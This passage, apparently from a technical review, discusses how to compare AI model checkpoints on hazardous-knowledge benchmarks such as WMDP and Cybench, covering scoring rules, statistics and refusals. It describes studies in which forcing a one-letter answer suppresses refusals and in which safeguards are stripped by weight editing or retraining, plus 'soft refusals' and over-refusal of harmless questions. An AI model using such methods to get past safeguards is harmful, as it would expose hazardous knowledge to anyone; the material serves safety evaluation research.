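Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about real risk than WMDP, because it covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. Sceptics reply that some of this know-how is physical skill, which no written test can measure. Ho and Berg partly accept this, but note that experts do not rank physical skill far above the other obstacles.

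Models are likely to refuse some questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, because a request for help with a failing virus experiment is close to what developers train them to decline. SecureBio had to leave out refused questions when it scored GPT-6 Astra on virology. A lower score after safety training could therefore come entirely from refusals. Some questions also include images, so a checkpoint that accepts only text cannot take the whole test.

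In chemistry, developers still rely on WMDP-Chem. It is the only chemistry-specific test among the chemical and biological evaluations listed in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Models rarely refuse its multiple-choice questions. Models do refuse some of the open-ended versions that Bowen and colleagues made, but those versions can't replace a knowledge test because answers were graded only on whether the model complied, not on whether its chemistry was right. Fewer unlearning results are available for comparison, because Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge. They were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

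Cybench is a harder cybersecurity test, a public set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to solve a practical problem, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. Meta gave each of four models a command line and ten attempts per challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 |
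|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 |

The model with the highest WMDP-Cyber score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. A difference of four challenges out of 40 could be chance, but these results give no sign that models with higher WMDP-Cyber scores are better at hacking. The comparison models date from 2025, so Cybench is probably much easier for the newest systems.

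Models can also refuse Cybench challenges in ways that are easy to miss. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to approach a challenge without attempting it, and called these replies possible "soft refusals". They may be part of why the model solved none of the eight challenges rated hard, though the other three models solved only one each. A grading program that checks only whether the model solved the challenge would record a soft refusal as a lack of ability.

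### Choosing questions for two checkpoints

Multiple-choice questions are the better starting point for finding out whether a model's knowledge has changed between two checkpoints, because refusals interfere with them least. For biology, the robust subset is a good main measure, reported alongside the cloze score and, for comparison with published results, the full score. If all three scores fall, the model has probably lost knowledge or the ability to use it. If the full and robust scores fall but the cloze score stays the same, the model may only have become worse at handling answer options.

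Subtracting one score from the other does not cancel out the effect of shortcuts, because training can change how well a model uses them. O'Brien and colleagues further trained their unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out hazardous biology. Its score on the robust subset rose by two points, probably because it had practiced the format. A two-point difference between a base model and its instruct version could therefore arise without any change in hazardous knowledge.

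The simplest remedy for WMDP-Cyber is to remove the harmless questions before looking at either checkpoint's answers. If that isn't possible, a model that has lost only dangerous knowledge should still score at least 30%.

A test on a related but harmless subject helps show whether a change is specific to hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and left out its virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. If the ordinary biology score falls as far as the WMDP-Bio score, the later training has probably damaged the model more broadly.

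The two checkpoints should also answer the same questions, so that evaluators can count which answers change. If 80 answers on the 868 robust questions go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, the score falls by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, calculated from the 120 changed answers. If the two scores came from separate sets of 868 questions, the margin would be about 4.6 points, and the fall could be due to chance. On Cybench's 40 challenges, one changed result moves the score by 2.5 points, so only a large difference is good evidence of a real change.

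The Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench are more useful for estimating what a person could get out of each checkpoint, if the tester counts refusals separately from wrong answers. A test designed to measure refusals is better for studying the refusals themselves. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces such a test for biology. It grades topics by risk and includes benign topics, so testers can also detect when a model has started refusing harmless questions.

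## Scoring answers when the model may refuse

An evaluator comparing two checkpoints has to decide what counts as the model's answer. Likelihood scoring takes the answer from the model's probabilities before it writes anything, and generated-answer scoring takes it from the finished text. When the model would refuse a question, likelihood scoring can still record a correct answer, while generated-answer scoring records a refusal.

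### Two rules applied to one question

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

Likelihood scoring needs only the first round of probabilities. The prompt x contains the question, the four options and usually a cue such as "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the highest:

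answer(x) = the letter a in {A, B, C, D} with the largest P(a | x)

The score is the share of questions on which this letter is correct. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to WMDP because the rule gives a valid answer even when the model's most probable reply is a refusal.

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a complete reply r. A grader, which may be a pattern-matching program or another language model, then sorts the reply into one of the four letters, a refusal or an unreadable answer. If g(rᵢ) is the grader's verdict on the reply to question i, yᵢ is the right answer and N is the number of questions, then

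score = (number of questions where g(rᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

A refusal never matches yᵢ, so it lowers the score exactly as a wrong answer does.

Suppose the right answer to a question is B, and the model gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| Next token | Probability | Share of the four letters' total |
|---|---|---|
| "I", opening a refusal | 0.55 | – |
| A | 0.05 | 11% |
| B | 0.30 | 67% |
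| C | 0.06 | 13% |
| D | 0.04 | 9% |

If the program always picks the most probable token, the reply starts with "I" and continues as a refusal, so generated-answer scoring records a refusal. Likelihood scoring ignores the 0.55 probability of "I" and records B, the correct answer. If the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model will start to refuse in about 55 runs out of 100 and answer B in about 30, so a single run gives a poor estimate of how often the model refuses this question.

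Before safety training, the same model might have given "I" a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.65, with the other letters in the same proportions as in the table. Both rules would then have recorded B. After training, the likelihood score is unchanged and the generated-answer score has fallen, as expected if the model still has the knowledge and withholds it. The likelihood score can show this only if safety training leaves B ahead of the other letters. Some training changes the ranking of the letters, which lowers the likelihood score too.

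### How each rule can misread an answer

Likelihood scoring dates from before chatbots. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Researchers therefore ranked the answer choices by probability instead. The method still suits base models, which also follow instructions poorly. With instruct models, the first token may be the start of a sentence rather than an answer choice.

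*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways first-token scoring causes errors. The model may begin with a preamble such as "Sure" and give its answer later, or the first token may look like an answer without being one. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" starts with the letter A, and likelihood scoring would count the probability of that token towards option A.

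A model can also give the same answer letter as different tokens, such as "a" and "A". Easley and Farquhar combine the values for equivalent tokens, which changed the model's top answer in many cases. If "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.10 and "b" 0.02, then B wins when only capitals count, but A wins by 0.35 to 0.32 when both forms do. Two checkpoints may prefer different forms, so the evaluator has to apply the same rule to both.

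How much these errors matter depends on the model. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first-token letter with the written answer on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text but 34.9% from the first token. For Mixtral 8x7b, which followed the answer instruction better, they differed on 9% of questions and the accuracies were within half a point. Easley and Farquhar likewise trust first-token probabilities only when a model is reasonably competent at following instructions. Both models date from 2023, so the gap may differ in current ones. Still, the Llama result shows that an evaluator who scored one checkpoint by likelihood and the other by written answers could find a six-point change caused entirely by the scoring.

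Refusals shift the scores in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its score there was far lower when measured from written answers than from first tokens. An overall score can hide both effects by combining them.

Accuracy can also be hard to interpret when an instruct model puts nearly all its probability on one first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruct version of Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, while its base model spread the probability more widely. If a model gave the first token of a refusal that much probability, the four answer letters would share at most 0.005. The order of their probabilities might still reflect knowledge, but that can't be assumed. An evaluator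 can check by reporting the total probability of the four letters and calculating accuracy separately for questions where that total is very small.

Many evaluators cannot see these probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models offered no such function. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore used likelihood scoring for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones. When a table combines both methods in this way, differences between open-weight and closed models come partly from the scoring.

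Scores for generated answers depend on the grader. While building the tests for *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras read the replies next to their scores and found that a bug in a text-matching rule had produced a false gap of 48 points on factual questions. Length limits can also cut off a reply before the answer. Some of his calls to Gemini 3 Pro went through a route with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where the grader could not read 3.0% of multiple-choice replies, compared with 0.6% on two other routes.

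Researchers also disagree about how to score a reply with no readable answer. Gringras counted such replies as wrong. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) left them out of the accuracy calculation. If a model answers 570 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives 50 unreadable replies, it scores 57% by the first method and 60% by the second. The same choice arises for refusals, where it can change the score much more.

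Some scoring programs combine the two rules. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that takes the most probable token as the answer if it is one of the four letters, and otherwise takes the most probable letter. For the question in the table, it would discard "I" and record B. Refusals would therefore not lower the score, though a reader who saw only that the program "takes the model's top token" might expect them to.

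### What has to match between the two checkpoints

Even with one scoring rule, an evaluator can create a difference by giving the two checkpoints different prompts. Four choices matter most.

The chat template, the set of markers around each message, can raise or lower accuracy by a large amount. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template lowered accuracy on mathematics questions in all six models tested. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), the template raised Llama 3's question-answering accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% when the model was given no retrieved documents. With 14 retrieved documents, the template lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 35.2%, so no fixed correction could account for both results.

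Some researchers leave the template out for every model. *LLM DNA* (2025), a paper on tracing which models descend from which, recommends this as the fairer comparison because chat-tuned models then receive text in the same form as their base models. But removing the template may also change how cautiously a model replies. *As a Language Model* (2026) tested eight instruct models and found that "as a language model" disclaimers fell from 53% to 36% of replies when the template was removed. Some models open their refusals with the same words, though a disclaimer is not itself a refusal. A plain prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing knowledge, but a poor one for measuring how often users would meet a refusal.

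A sensible compromise is to use the plain prompt for the main comparison and the template as a check. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 models, measuring how well they agreed with a reference ranking. The instruct version did better than its base model at every size with either prompt, but the template greatly increased one of the measured values for two of the instruct models. If a result has the same direction with both prompts but differs in magnitude, the evaluator should claim only the direction.

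Worked examples in the prompt can also shift the answers. Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat a sample question whose answer was C, followed by opinion-survey questions. The model's most probable letter was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was told to start with a letter. Both checkpoints need the same examples, with the right answers spread over all four letters. The layout of the examples should also match. The LFM2 program turns each example into a separate exchange in a conversation, which suits instruct models better than base models.

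The answer instruction is the sentence that tells the model how to reply, for example with a single letter. Wang and colleagues found that stricter instructions generally reduced refusals on survey questions. The effect can be much larger on WMDP.

The last choice is whether to let the model reason before answering. With reasoning on, the answer may appear in the reasoning, the final reply or both, and *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that different extraction programs can take different answers from the same output. Evaluators can avoid this by letting the model reason first and then reading the probabilities of the answer letters, as the consistency-training researchers did with Qwen3-8B. But if the model decides to refuse while reasoning, the probabilities are read after that decision and may no longer show what it would have answered.

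A mismatch usually leaves signs in the results:

| Choice | What to keep the same | Sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | With or without it for both, ideally both ways | Scores on harmless subjects change as much as the WMDP score, and the four letters have a low total probability in one checkpoint |
| Worked examples | The same questions, order and layout | One checkpoint picks a particular letter far more than a quarter of the time |
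| Answer instruction | The same words | Refusals or long replies appear in one checkpoint only, while accuracy on answered questions stays the same |
| Reasoning | On or off for both, with the same length limit | The largest changes are on questions that need calculation, and one checkpoint has more cut-off replies |

None of these signs proves that the prompt caused the difference, because safety training can cause some of them too. New refusals, for example, are an intended result of that training. The evaluator can test the prompt's effect by running one checkpoint with both prompts. If the difference still appears, the prompt caused at least part of it.

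### The instruction to answer with a letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports an experiment in which models refused many open-ended WMDP questions but almost no multiple-choice ones. The experiment also shows which part of the multiple-choice format causes the difference. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave the whole test to the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the answer options. To remove the options, they had to reword 830 questions that made no sense without them, such as those beginning "Which of the following". They used each model's chat template throughout and kept reasoning off.

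They asked Llama the open-ended version of each question ten times and Qwen eight times, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". About 10% of Llama's replies and about 1.3% of Qwen's were refusals. They then grouped the questions by how often each model refused them. For Llama, the groups were questions refused in no runs, in one to five, and in six or more.

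In multiple choice, Epifantsev and colleagues looked at the single most probable next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. This definition is broad enough to include a harmless preamble, yet almost no answers met it, even on questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form. In several subject areas, accuracy on those questions was at least as high as on questions it had never refused, and they found no statistically significant correlation between the number of refusals and a correct multiple-choice answer.

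The lack of a significant correlation does not prove that accuracy was equal, particularly for Qwen, which refused so few questions that parts of the analysis had only 67 to use. The open-ended answers were also not graded for correctness, and choosing the right option takes less knowledge than writing the answer unaided.

The two versions also had different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the question. The model had instructions to output only a letter in the multiple-choice version and to answer as accurately as possible in the open-ended version. Either the answer options or the instruction could have caused the drop in refusals.

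Epifantsev and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer options and varying the instruction. They measured the refusal signal, which is the probability that the model's first token is one that typically opens a refusal. For Llama this token is "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other open-ended replies. On 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice, the signal was about 0.5 when the prompt did not ask for a letter. An instruction to answer with only a letter cut the signal to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the signal between 0.34 and 0.52.

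The options themselves therefore did not cause the refusals to stop. The result held for three wordings of the instruction, whether it was in the system prompt or next to the question, and Qwen behaved the same way. The 0.75 may be inflated, because the researchers had selected these questions partly for being answered correctly under such an instruction. This selection is less of a concern for the fall in the refusal signal, which also occurred on questions that the model got wrong.

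### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for where in the model refusal disappears. They used a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. With the letter instruction, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise was the same for refused and never-refused questions, and the refusal signal stayed near zero at every layer. On open-ended questions, the signal built up gradually from about layer 11 in Llama and was clearly higher for questions the model mostly refused.

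A second measurement used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it doesn't:

r = average(activations on refused prompts) − average(activations on other prompts)

They calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction r and the activations on each WMDP question, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For questions that Llama mostly refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and openly harmful ones about 0.34. In multiple choice, the model's internal state on a hazardous question therefore looked much like its state on a harmless one. Removing the refusal direction from the activations hardly changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so the direction does not seem to contain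 the answer.

These measurements show that early commitment to a letter and weak refusal activity occur together. To test whether early commitment causes the weak refusal activity, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal signal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

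This supports a modest causal link. A signal of 0.05 is still a tenth of the level without the letter instruction, so these heads account for a small part of the suppression. In Qwen, the refusal signal did not return, and the similarity measurements were weak and based on few questions. Both models have about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the researchers derived the refusal direction from a different collection of harmful prompts. The behavioral finding is better supported than the explanation for it.

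A simpler explanation for much of the behavior is that a model told to write one letter cannot refuse without breaking that instruction. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Across 14 models, requiring a choice among harmful options weakened refusals, and adding an explicit option to refuse restored them in most of the models tested with it. The questions in that study had only harmful options, whereas WMDP questions are ordinary exam questions with one right answer. In both experiments, though, the form of reply a model was allowed to give affected whether it refused.

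### Format effects on other tests

Format also affects scores on questions that aren't hazardous. Gringras gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 19.6 points on a test of whether models resist agreeing with a user's opinions, 5.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and 4.8 points on a test of social bias, but they were 9.2 points lower on MMLU.

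The question format can change which model scores highest. On the opinion test, GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1%, and Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form with 75.0%.

A program extracted the answer letters in Gringras's multiple-choice version, but a language model judged the open-ended replies. The score differences between the two versions therefore reflect both format and grading, as he acknowledges. He did not test hazardous knowledge, and his scores measure safe or accurate answers, not refusals. His experiment confirms that format can change a score by as much as many of the before-and-after differences evaluators want to explain, but it cannot show how large the effect would be on WMDP or in which direction.

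The MMLU result is relevant to anyone who removes the options from WMDP, because an open-ended score can be lower even when the model never refuses. Models are worse at producing an answer than at recognising one, and some questions lose information when their options are removed. In one part of the experiment, the gap on MMLU shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points when Gringras dropped three questions whose wording referred to the missing options.

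Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals to open-ended questions by matching phrases, which would miss a reply that politely avoids the question. Their near-zero multiple-choice figure is more reliable because it depends only on whether the top token is a letter.

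### What a multiple-choice score is evidence about

A multiple-choice WMDP score is evidence of what a model knows, not of whether its safeguards work, because the usual instruction to answer with a letter suppresses the refusals an evaluator would need to see. A model with a high score may still refuse to help someone who asks an open question, and safety training may have worked even if the score didn't change.

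Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models of five sizes with their safeguards and again after removing them. WMDP-Bio accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, barely changed, but compliance with open-ended requests about biological weapons typically rose from under 5% to as much as 95%. Someone who looked only at WMDP-Bio accuracy would have concluded that the safeguards made no difference.

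To combine the measures, they multiply accuracy by compliance. A model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests gets 0.04, and the same model with 95% compliance gets 0.81. They note that the product is a rough estimate because it assumes a model would answer dangerous questions as accurately as WMDP's milder ones. It can also miss other damage. Some ways of removing the safeguards lowered the models' scores on written answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, but the multiple-choice scores showed little of this drop.

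The evaluator should test the model both before and after safety training, using likelihood scoring on multiple-choice questions to see whether knowledge has changed and measuring refusals on open-ended questions to see whether behavior has. Epifantsev and colleagues similarly recommend reporting an open-ended test alongside any multiple-choice score cited as evidence of safety.

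## Multiple-choice scores before and after safety training

Three papers from 2025 give WMDP scores for two checkpoints of the same model. O'Brien et al. tested two base models and their instruct versions on biology. The same four researchers wrote the other two papers, Bowen et al. and Dombrowski et al. In both, they started from instruct models and made helpful-only versions by undoing the refusals. These helpful-only versions should differ from the instruct models mainly in how often they refuse, whereas base models differ from their instruct versions in much besides safety training.

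The last column of the table gives the instruct model's score, so a lower number there would suggest that safety training had reduced the model's performance. All scores are percentages. O'Brien and colleagues measured the pairs that include a base model, Bowen and colleagues measured those with only a chemistry score, and Dombrowski and colleagues measured those with three scores in a cell. "Edited" means that the researchers removed the refusals by changing the weights directly, and "retrained" means that they removed them by further training.

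| Model | Compared with | WMDP questions | Scoring rule | Comparison model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | Base | Biology, full set | Likelihood | 61.04 | 63.86 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Base | Biology, robust subset | Likelihood | 52.42 | 53.69 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Base | Biology, cloze subset | Probability of the answer text | 36.15 | 38.10 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Base | Biology, full set | Likelihood | 67.32 | 66.38 |
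| OLMo-2 7B | Base | Biology, robust subset | Likelihood | 58.29 | 56.45 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Base | Biology, cloze subset | Probability of the answer text | 42.94 | 45.35 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Helpful-only, retrained | Chemistry | Likelihood | 23 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Helpful-only, retrained | Chemistry | Likelihood | 29 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Helpful-only, retrained | Chemistry | Likelihood | 52 | 54 |
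| Llama-3.1 70B | Helpful-only, retrained | Chemistry | Likelihood | 64 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Helpful-only, retrained | Chemistry | Likelihood | 66 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 56 / 40 / 36 | 57 / 40 / 36 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 66 / 47 / 40 | 66 / 46 / 40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 74 / 54 / 46 | 73 / 53 / 46 |
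| Llama-3.1 70B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 82 / 66 / 55 | 83 / 67 / 56 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 82 / 65 / 58 | 82 / 65 / 57 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | Helpful-only, retrained | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 85 / 74 / 62 | 85 / 73 / 62 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Helpful-only, retrained | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 45 / 32 / 33 | 51 / 37 / 34 |
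| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 65 / 42 / 41 | 67 / 44 / 41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 74 / 49 / 53 | 75 / 50 / 53 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 81 / 61 / 62 | 81 / 61 / 61 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Helpful-only, edited | Biology / chemistry / cyber | Likelihood | 84 / 62 / 64 | 84 / 64 / 63 |

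No instruct model scores more than two points below its comparison model. The largest deficit is OLMo-2's 1.84 points on the robust biology subset.

### Base models and their instruct versions

The instruct version of Google's Gemma-3 4B scored higher than the base model on all three sets of biology questions. On the full set, it answered 813 questions correctly, compared with 777 for the base model. Of the 36 extra correct answers, 25 came from the 405 shortcut questions, which models can often answer from the options alone, and only 11 came from the other 868. The later training seems to have improved the model's ability to pick answers from the options more than its knowledge of biology.

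OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed a different pattern. Its instruct version lost 16 correct answers on the robust subset but gained four on the shortcut questions and 26 on the cloze subset, which omits the answer options. If the later training had erased much hazardous biology, the cloze score should have fallen along with the robust one, since both subsets come from the same 1,273 questions. The model may have become slightly worse at weighing options and slightly better at recognising a correct answer, but chance could also explain these scores.

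Ordinary training choices can also move a score, as two other models in the same results show. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu-3 8B share a base model, which Meta and the Allen Institute each trained further in their own way. Tülu scored 2.8 points lower than Meta's version on the full set (69.60% against 72.43%) but 3.5 points higher on the cloze subset (49.81% against 46.28%). These gaps are at least as large as any between a base model and its instruct version in the table, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence about safety training.

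The closest equivalent for cybersecurity is *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, by Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco (2025). They compared Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model Cisco had made by training Llama 3.1 8B on a large body of security text, with its instruct version on three multiple-choice tests of security knowledge. They put five solved examples in each prompt and averaged the scores over ten runs. They called the differences negligible, though elsewhere in the report they describe a mild loss.

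New facts learned after pretraining can hide a loss of knowledge. This common problem is less likely in this pair because Weerawardhena and colleagues relied on pretraining for the model's security knowledge and tried not to teach it new security facts afterwards. The instruct version had no dedicated safety training beyond standard instruction tuning, but it refused or safely answered 92% of 400 malicious requests. It had evidently learned to turn down such requests without losing much of what the tests measure.

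However, the tests cover general security knowledge, much of which is harmless. Weerawardhena and colleagues also warn that each model's ability to follow instructions partly obscures how much it knows. They left out a test with short written answers because instruct models tend to give long answers even when the examples are short.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Likelihood scoring gives the same result every time, so repeating the test would not change Gemma's scores. The uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The 1,273 biology questions stand in for many others that experts could have written, and a different 1,273 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

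SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. For Gemma's base model, the standard error is √(0.6104 × 0.3896 / 1,273), or about 1.37 percentage points. For the instruct version it is about 1.35 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(1.37² + 1.35²) ≈ 1.92 points

The gap of 2.82 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally knowledgeable models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, and researchers usually ask for a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The other five gaps between base and instruct models range from 0.5 to 1.1 standard errors.

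The two scores are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. If a set happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them may hardly change. A paired test takes this into account by looking only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Let g be the number that only the instruct model answered correctly and l the number that only the base model answered correctly. If neither model is better, g and l should be about equal, and the size of the difference in standard errors is

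z = (g − l) / √(g + l)

For Gemma, g − l is 36, but the published percentages do not determine g + l, the number of questions on which the models differed. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the change if that number is above about 340. For example, 218 gains and 182 losses would give 400 differing questions and a z of 1.8, which chance could reasonably explain, while 68 gains and 32 losses would give 100 differing questions and a z of 3.6, which would make chance very unlikely.

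Treating the scores as independent assumes that the models differed on about 600 questions, as two unrelated models with these scores would. Two checkpoints of one model probably differ on fewer, so the figure of 1.5 standard errors likely understates the evidence for a real gain. Anyone with both models' answers could calculate the exact figure. Stronger evidence for a gain would still not show which part of the later training caused it.

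Published error margins sometimes leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that their instruct model scored 83.0% on CyberMetric-500, a test of 500 security questions, with a margin of 0.5 points. That margin is the spread in scores over ten runs on the same questions. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.7 points.

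Meta's report on CWM, a coding model, gives 95% confidence intervals that reflect the number of questions. For the four models in the report, the margins are 1.8 to 2.3 points in biology and 4.2 to 4.6 points in chemistry, which has fewer than a third as many questions. Larger changes can therefore go undetected in chemistry than in biology.

### Chemistry scores after removing refusals

Bowen and colleagues made their helpful-only models by giving five Llama-3 instruct models a small amount of further training. Llama-3.1 8B's chemistry score fell from 54% to 52%, a difference of about eight questions and well within chance, while Llama-3.3 70B's stayed at 66%. On a commonsense test, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the 8B model scored 80% and the 70B model 86% both before and after, so the further training did little general damage.

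Refusals changed much more. On the open-ended chemistry questions a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, the 8B model's refusal rate fell from 80% to 8% and the 70B model's from 64% to 21%. There were only 39 questions, so the 8B model went from about 31 refusals to 3, and the 70B model from about 25 to 8. Both falls are too large to be chance, but the rates are imprecise. On AdvBench, a separate collection of plainly harmful requests, the 8B model went from refusing 99% to refusing none.

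The chemistry scores of the two smallest models don't help show the effect of safety training. Llama-3.2 1B scored 22% before safety training and 23% after, and Llama-3.2 3B scored 28% before and 29% after. All four scores are within the range expected from guessing. A model scoring at that level has no measurable knowledge to lose or reveal, so its score would stay the same whatever safety training did.

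Near-chance scores like these are a reason to check the prompt before concluding that the small models lack chemistry knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the same two instruct models on the same questions and got 40% and 46%. Their results for the larger models were within three points of the earlier ones. Both studies used the same weights, so the differences must come from how the researchers presented the questions or read the answers, and the small models seem to have been more sensitive to this.

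Bowen and colleagues also graded the Llama models' open-ended replies for correctness. Accuracy rose from 15% to 23% for Llama-3.3 70B, fell from 15% to 5% for the 1B model, and didn't change for Llama-3.1 70B, although one might expect it to rise once a model stops refusing. With 39 questions, a change of eight points is about three answers. The 3B instruct model got credit for answering 18% of the questions correctly while refusing 84%, which is impossible without grading errors. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and trust the multiple-choice scores more.

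### The Safety Gap study

Dombrowski and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They tested six Llama-3 and five Qwen-2.5 instruct models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, in all three WMDP subjects. They also measured compliance, the share of dangerous open-ended requests that a model tries to answer. They used 283 requests in biology, 312 in chemistry and 516 in cybersecurity, so the compliance rates are much more precise than those based on 39 questions.

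Accuracy rose with model size in every subject. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, it rose from 57% to 85% in biology, from 40% to 73% in chemistry and from 36% to 62% in cybersecurity. Qwen-2.5 showed almost the same pattern. These increases show that the questions can distinguish models with more knowledge of these subjects from models with less, at least over this range.

The researchers edited nine of the models to remove their refusals, which changed the scores very little. Of the 27 comparisons across the three subjects, the rounded score stayed the same in 12, fell in nine and rose in six, and no change was larger than two points. The edited models also answered harmless trivia questions about as well as before, so the comparison is fairly clean.

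Further training sometimes lowered scores more. After training on about a thousand harmless replies, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 63% to 54% on the cybersecurity questions, and the 32-billion-parameter one fell from 61% to 53%. With 1,987 questions, each fall is at least five standard errors. The edited versions of both models kept their scores, which suggests the retraining caused the falls. A researcher who had only the retrained versions might have concluded that the safeguarded model knew more than the helpful-only one. The falls also show that the WMDP test can detect a moderate loss, so the small changes elsewhere are not just due to an insensitive test.

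Qwen-2.5 0.5B was an exception throughout. The editing method failed on it, and retraining it on harmful requests lowered its biology score from 51% to 45% and its compliance from 74% to 51%. Training on harmless replies raised the biology score to 54% or 55%. Further training appears to change a model this small in many ways, so its results are weak evidence about refusals.

Editing changed compliance far more than accuracy. Before editing, four of the six Llama models complied with 3% or less of the biology requests, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with 18% and 39%, and the Qwen models with between 20% and 75%. After editing, every model with at least seven billion parameters complied with 98% or more.

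### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues call the product of WMDP accuracy and compliance a model's effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is the difference between the product without safeguards and the product with them. The biology figures work out as follows, using the edited version where there is one and a retrained version for Llama-3.1 405B:

| Model | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without | Product with safeguards | Product without |
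|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
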